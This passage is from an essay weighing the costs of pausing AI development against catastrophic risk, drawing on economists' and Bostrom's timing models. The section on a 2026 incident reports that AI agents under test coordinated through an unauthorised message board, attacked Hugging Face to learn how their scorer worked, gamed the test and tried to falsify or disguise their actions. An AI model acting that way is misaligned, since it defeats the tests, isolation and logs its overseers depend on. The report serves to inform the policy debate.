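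The Pascal's mugging objection works against people who admit that the chance of catastrophe is tiny. Alexander's estimate of 33% is not tiny, so his critics have to show that it is wrong. A Pascal's mugging could also justify any amount of haste, based on a minute chance that the next AI system would end all disease.

Broughel also compares prevention with "resilience", meaning reliance on markets and growing wealth to cope with harms. Across eight scenarios, he finds resilience better in four and prevention clearly better in none, and he suggests resilience as the default. But in two of those four scenarios advanced AI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two no policy can achieve its aim. Where the danger is real and a rule could prevent it, his answer is "prevention or resilience", so counting scenarios doesn't settle which is better, just as it didn't settle the starship case.

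### Rules that raise the risk

Taleb's example of cockpit doors also shows that a safety rule can create a new, unseen danger even when it reduces the old one. Airlines reinforced the doors after 2001, and in March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Broughel fears that an AI pause would restrain well-meaning developers and leave the field to rogue states and criminals. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses short invented stories to describe other ways rules could backfire. In one, a safety researcher wants to investigate a new model's capabilities, but her manager makes her work on a minor face-recognition fault instead because the regulator won't approve the model until it is fixed. In another, the United States bans advanced AI and the research moves abroad.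 Within four years the world faces the same danger, but from laboratories in countries less concerned about safety. The incentives in these stories are believable, though the stories are not evidence that any of this will happen.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that governments are suited to dealing with the risk. In the discussion below the post, Tabarrok argues that companies often take a longer view than politicians. A farmer about to retire still looks after the soil because ruined land would sell for less, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. This argument holds for damage that a buyer can detect and that falls on the owner, but a company's share price doesn't include the losses of other people its AI might kill. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but asks whether governments can be relied on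 to improve them.

Kokotajlo replied that supporters of regulation already know how often it fails. They want to try anyway because they believe "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who expect doom should be especially careful not to make things worse, since their best hope is that they are mistaken. He thought the strictest rules could lead to totalitarianism, or put governments in charge of a technical problem that companies would handle better. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery, which also often goes badly but is still worth trying when the patient will otherwise die.

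Someone who thinks the risk from AI is low has little reason to accept the comparison with surgery, because surgeons perform dangerous operations on dying patients, not on people with a small chance of falling ill. But Kokotajlo's minimum proposal is much milder than surgery. He would make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe. He would also welcome a pause, partly because companies would find it harder to turn a simple halt to their advantage than a complicated set of rules.

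### The Hugging Face break-in

Broughel wrote that there would presumably be early signs before an AI catastrophe. An incident in July 2026 looks like such a sign. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

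One agent started a message board in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent successfully disguised a command, though only in small tests.

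So part of the risk can now be seen. Before such incidents, a sceptic could call large-scale, coordinated misbehaviour by AI agents a hypothesis. Broughel's demand for evidence of a problem was hard to meet then and is easier to meet now. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

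The catastrophe remains unseen. These agents were trying to pass a test, and in a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Ajeya Cotra's personal view, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Nobody knows how to measure that distance, so the estimate is weak evidence. Cotra warns more convincingly that future agents could conceal their actions better, and that people may not get such a clear signal again.

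Defenders of trial and error can fairly answer that people found and studied this failure before anything worse happened. But people can learn only from failures they notice. Greenblatt reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The investigators could examine only the dates OpenAI chose, and OpenAI could redact what they published. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers study the most serious ones. That would be far less burdensome than a pause, and it would give both sides better evidence.

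### Where the money would go instead

Bastiat didn't write this, but his reasoning also implies that the loss from a pause is the value of the halted work minus the value of whatever replaces it. In the window story, the six francs go either to the glazier or to the shoemaker. Similarly, if a government halts frontier training, the money and the engineers remain available for other uses. Some of the engineers might adapt existing models for hospitals, and investors would put their money into something else.

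Suppose, using invented numbers, that $100 billion spent on frontier training would have produced benefits worth $180 billion, and that the same money produces $130 billion elsewhere. The pause then costs $50 billion, not $180 billion. Bastiat reasoned in much the same way about the soldier at Metz, who could go home and plough. A critic who counts all of AI's expected output as the cost of a pause ignores what the money would produce elsewhere, like someone who counts what the garrison town loses when the soldier leaves but not what he produces on the farm.

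The remaining loss could still be very large. Investors chose AI because they expected more from it than from the alternatives, and specialised chips may have few other uses. If AI would multiply economic growth, the next-best use of the money is worth so much less that subtracting its value barely reduces the loss. The correction matters more if AI is a useful but fairly ordinary technology. The correction also assumes that the money and engineers leave frontier AI altogether. If they move to laboratories in a country without a pause, the world may lose few of the products, but it will avoid little of the danger.

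## Weighing forgone benefits against catastrophic risk

Delayed cures and averted catastrophes can both be measured in lives, so it makes sense to ask how much a pause must reduce risk to justify the delay. The following rough calculation is the author's own. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of humanity. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent all these deaths, and that a pause delays this by one year. The pause then leads to 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point saves about 83 million existing lives on average, so the pause saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

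| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.37 points |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.075 points |
| A hundredth | 620,000 | 0.0075 points |

The share should include only deaths that the halted systems alone could prevent. If most of the cures can come from AI that the pause doesn't cover, the threshold is low. A slow rollout doesn't lower the threshold, though, because a year's delay pushes back every stage by a year.

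Whether a pause is justified also depends on the starting risk. Someone who agrees with Scott Alexander's estimate of 33% needs the pause to remove only about 1/44 of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% could not justify the pause in the top row even if it made AI perfectly safe. Nobody knows how much a year's pause would reduce the risk. It could have no effect, or even increase the risk if the work moves to less careful developers.

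### Launching now or never

The figure of 170,000 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which makes a more elaborate calculation. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. The rival impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice.

He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He prefers the case of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who will die fairly soon without it. (Daniel Kokotajlo's surgery was regulation. Bostrom's is the launch itself.)

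In his simplest model, people today have on average 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

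If success would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold falls to 33%. Bostrom also considers the case where life after the launch is better as well as longer. If each year is twice as good, the 60 years count as 120 and the threshold rises to 67%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years, a number Bostrom later said he had picked somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. It also assumes that the only alternative is never going ahead. A patient might sensibly accept surgery with a 90% risk if today is the only chance to have it, but refuse if waiting until next spring would lower the risk to 10%.

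### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for that. Safety researchers remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Another year of waiting costs those who die during it their chance of a very long life, and gives everyone else a better chance of surviving the launch. The best moment to launch is when the loss catches up with the gain. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula in his appendix gives these results:

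| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the deaths during the delay. If it falls by 90% a year, the danger is nearly gone within two years, so waiting longer adds little safety. Long waits make sense only at rates in between, and mostly when the starting risk is high.

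The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 more years on average. That is more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%, which is low because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. Putting 0.75% into the formula lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years. The right answer is somewhere between the two, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

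Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the wait, because the extra centuries count for less, although it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better. Reluctance to gamble one's present life for a very long one also lengthens the wait.

Bostrom's most important refinement concerns when safety research works best. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months after AGI is built, fairly rapid for about a year after that, and then slower. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually falls between building AGI and deploying it, and lasts from a few months to a few years. If decision-makers can also choose how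 fast to develop AGI, the best policy in the model is often to develop it quickly and then pause, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

That advice works only if a laboratory can safely hold a finished but undeployed system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. If a system can do serious damage before its launch, much of the risk comes during the period that Bostrom wants developers to hurry towards.

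He is wary of pauses in practice. A ban with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military, and a temporary halt could become permanent. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most, so such a pause would often be shorter than the one his model recommends. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

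### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects that disclaimer. He calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown a conclusion that politicians and AI executives may well act on. He also objects that the models measure how long and how well people live but largely ignore what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking that gamble, and points out that the paper never mentions consent.

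Commenters made similar objections when the paper appeared online, and Bostrom answered some of them. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. He also replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He conceded that people might quote the paper carelessly.

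His first reply is reasonable, but the results change a lot if the view is only part of the truth. One commenter proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch by about two-thirds, from 19% to about 6%.

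Another commenter pointed out that the simplest model can't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that the model measures only the effect on life expectancy, and that his later models include some of what it omits. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to proceed.

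Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-aging medicine, or in freezing the dying for later revival, would justify a longer wait, but noted that the medicine has advanced slowly and that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. The paper tests a sharp fall in ordinary mortality, which lengthens the best pause, though not dramatically unless people also give the distant future a lot of weight. Others objected that death isn't the worst outcome, because whoever controls a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models leave out this possibility, and including it would lower every threshold.

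### Counting future generations

Bostrom himself made the best-known case that, on the impersonal view, safety comes far ahead of speed. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, subtitled "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", first argues that if humanity could eventually settle other star systems, every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, and no one will notice their absence. But the resources of space will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of them, whereas extinction loses everything. If the usable future lasts a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

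Even on this view, waiting forever isn't the best choice, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching against that background risk. He was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept more risk. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), and the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years. The risk at launch is then just under 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's person-affecting model.

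### Growth against extinction risk

The benefits Bostrom counts are mostly extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth taking to become richer. In his first model, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 6% (1% of six times consumption), so society should continue. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at once.

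As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

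Jones's second model has a single risk, taken when society adopts AI. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% follows from the ceiling on well-being. When γ is 2, Jones puts current well-being at 6 and the ceiling at 7, so even infinite wealth would add only a sixth to the value of a year of life. If the economy would otherwise stand still, that gain would justify a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of the gain anyway, which lowers the justifiable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

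The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling. Extinction takes away years of life, and someone who expects to live 200 years instead of 100 gains them, so the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Critics of AI restrictions therefore have a far better argument in lost cures than in lost products or growth, unless one thinks that well-being keeps rising with wealth more or less indefinitely.

Jones also includes people who are not yet born. As he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares adopting AI with never having it, while the 2003 paper compares having a technology now with having it later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until further research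 can't make AI any safer. Houlden's extension of the model (2024) allows for safety progress during a pause. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, pausing was the best option in the model under some assumptions.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

These models treat the risk as known. Economists who assume that society learns about the risk disagree over whether uncertainty favours slower or faster adoption, because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

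Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can each switch to a new, faster-improving technology. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. In their example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, to about 8% after 20 years. The best policy is to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows, which takes about 40 years.

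Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and that the damage exceeds the benefits. In their model, if the technology improves faster, the best rollout takes almost 60 years. Rapid growth also makes a short delay less important, because so much of the gain lies in the future. Companies left to themselves will adopt too fast, because they bear only part of the damage.

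In this model, people learn about the technology's harms whether or not anyone uses it. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for harms such as misinformation or disrupted schooling, which depend on how millions of people respond. He assumes instead that people are more likely to discover AI's harms when they use it more widely.

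An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether people can stop using AI. Suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1, that there is a 40% chance it also does damage of 3, and that wide use for one period reveals whether it does. The first period has an expected loss of 0.2. If people can stop using AI when it proves harmful, the second period has a 60% chance of a benefit of 1 and otherwise no gain or loss, so the expected gain over both periods is 0.4. If they can't stop, the second period has another expected loss of 0.2, for a total of 0.4. Gans finds that a limited trial can still be worthwhile in the irreversible case, and that a planner who was inclined to adopt AI fully should become more cautious.

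Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn from early use but leave the question to later research, so their paper is closer to Gans's than it looks. Gans has the better model for a tutoring program that a school can drop, but use is a terrible way to learn about a system that might escape its developers' control, since a bad result could leave nobody to apply the lesson. Both papers are about adoption, whereas a pause on training would leave existing systems in use, so people would keep learning about them.

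Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, rests the case for a pause on learning something during it. That is a fair test, and Bostrom's late pause is designed to pass it because researchers would have the actual system to study. The pause would pass only if they could study that system safely.

### Whether a blocked cure is a harm

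All these calculations count a death that a pause fails to prevent the same as a death that AI causes. Some opponents of a pause think this is right. Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) defends faster development mainly for its benefits to billions of people alive today, starting with quicker medical progress. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one opponent of a pause compared a government that forcibly stops companies from finding cures to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. The gunman plainly harms the patient, who dies, and on this view the government would likewise harm the people whom the cures would have saved.

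A critic replied that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the patients whom later discoveries might have saved, and that those patients couldn't sue. The opponent of the pause answered that what matters is whether the deaths are a harm people should try to prevent, not whether anyone is legally liable. The critic conceded that anyone who dies is harmed, but attributed the harm to the disease, since patients have no right to a scientist's work. The critic thought that calling the pause itself harmful quietly raises the standard its supporters must meet, because people demand a stronger justification for harming someone than for failing to help. It would be fairer to say that fewer people would be saved during a pause.

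Bastiat's method supports opponents of a pause in one respect, since it counts the loss whether the pause harms people or only withholds a benefit from them. When the law stops Jacques from buying cheaper Belgian iron, Bastiat counts the book he would have bought with the savings as a loss, without asking whether Jacques had a right to it. But the distinction between harming and withholding a benefit still affects how much weight the loss deserves, and it is awkward for people who want to speed AI up. A developer who builds a system that might kill people exposes them to harm in the ordinary sense, mostly without their consent. If harming is worse than withholding a benefit, that counts against the developer more than against the government.

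The two medical examples also differ in how immediate the help is. The surgeon has a patient on the table and an operation that works, whereas most of the cures that a pause would delay are still undiscovered, and nobody can say whom they would save. A rule that keeps a tested AI diagnostic tool out of a hospital is close to the gunman's case, while a halt to training the next frontier model is closer to the scientist's.
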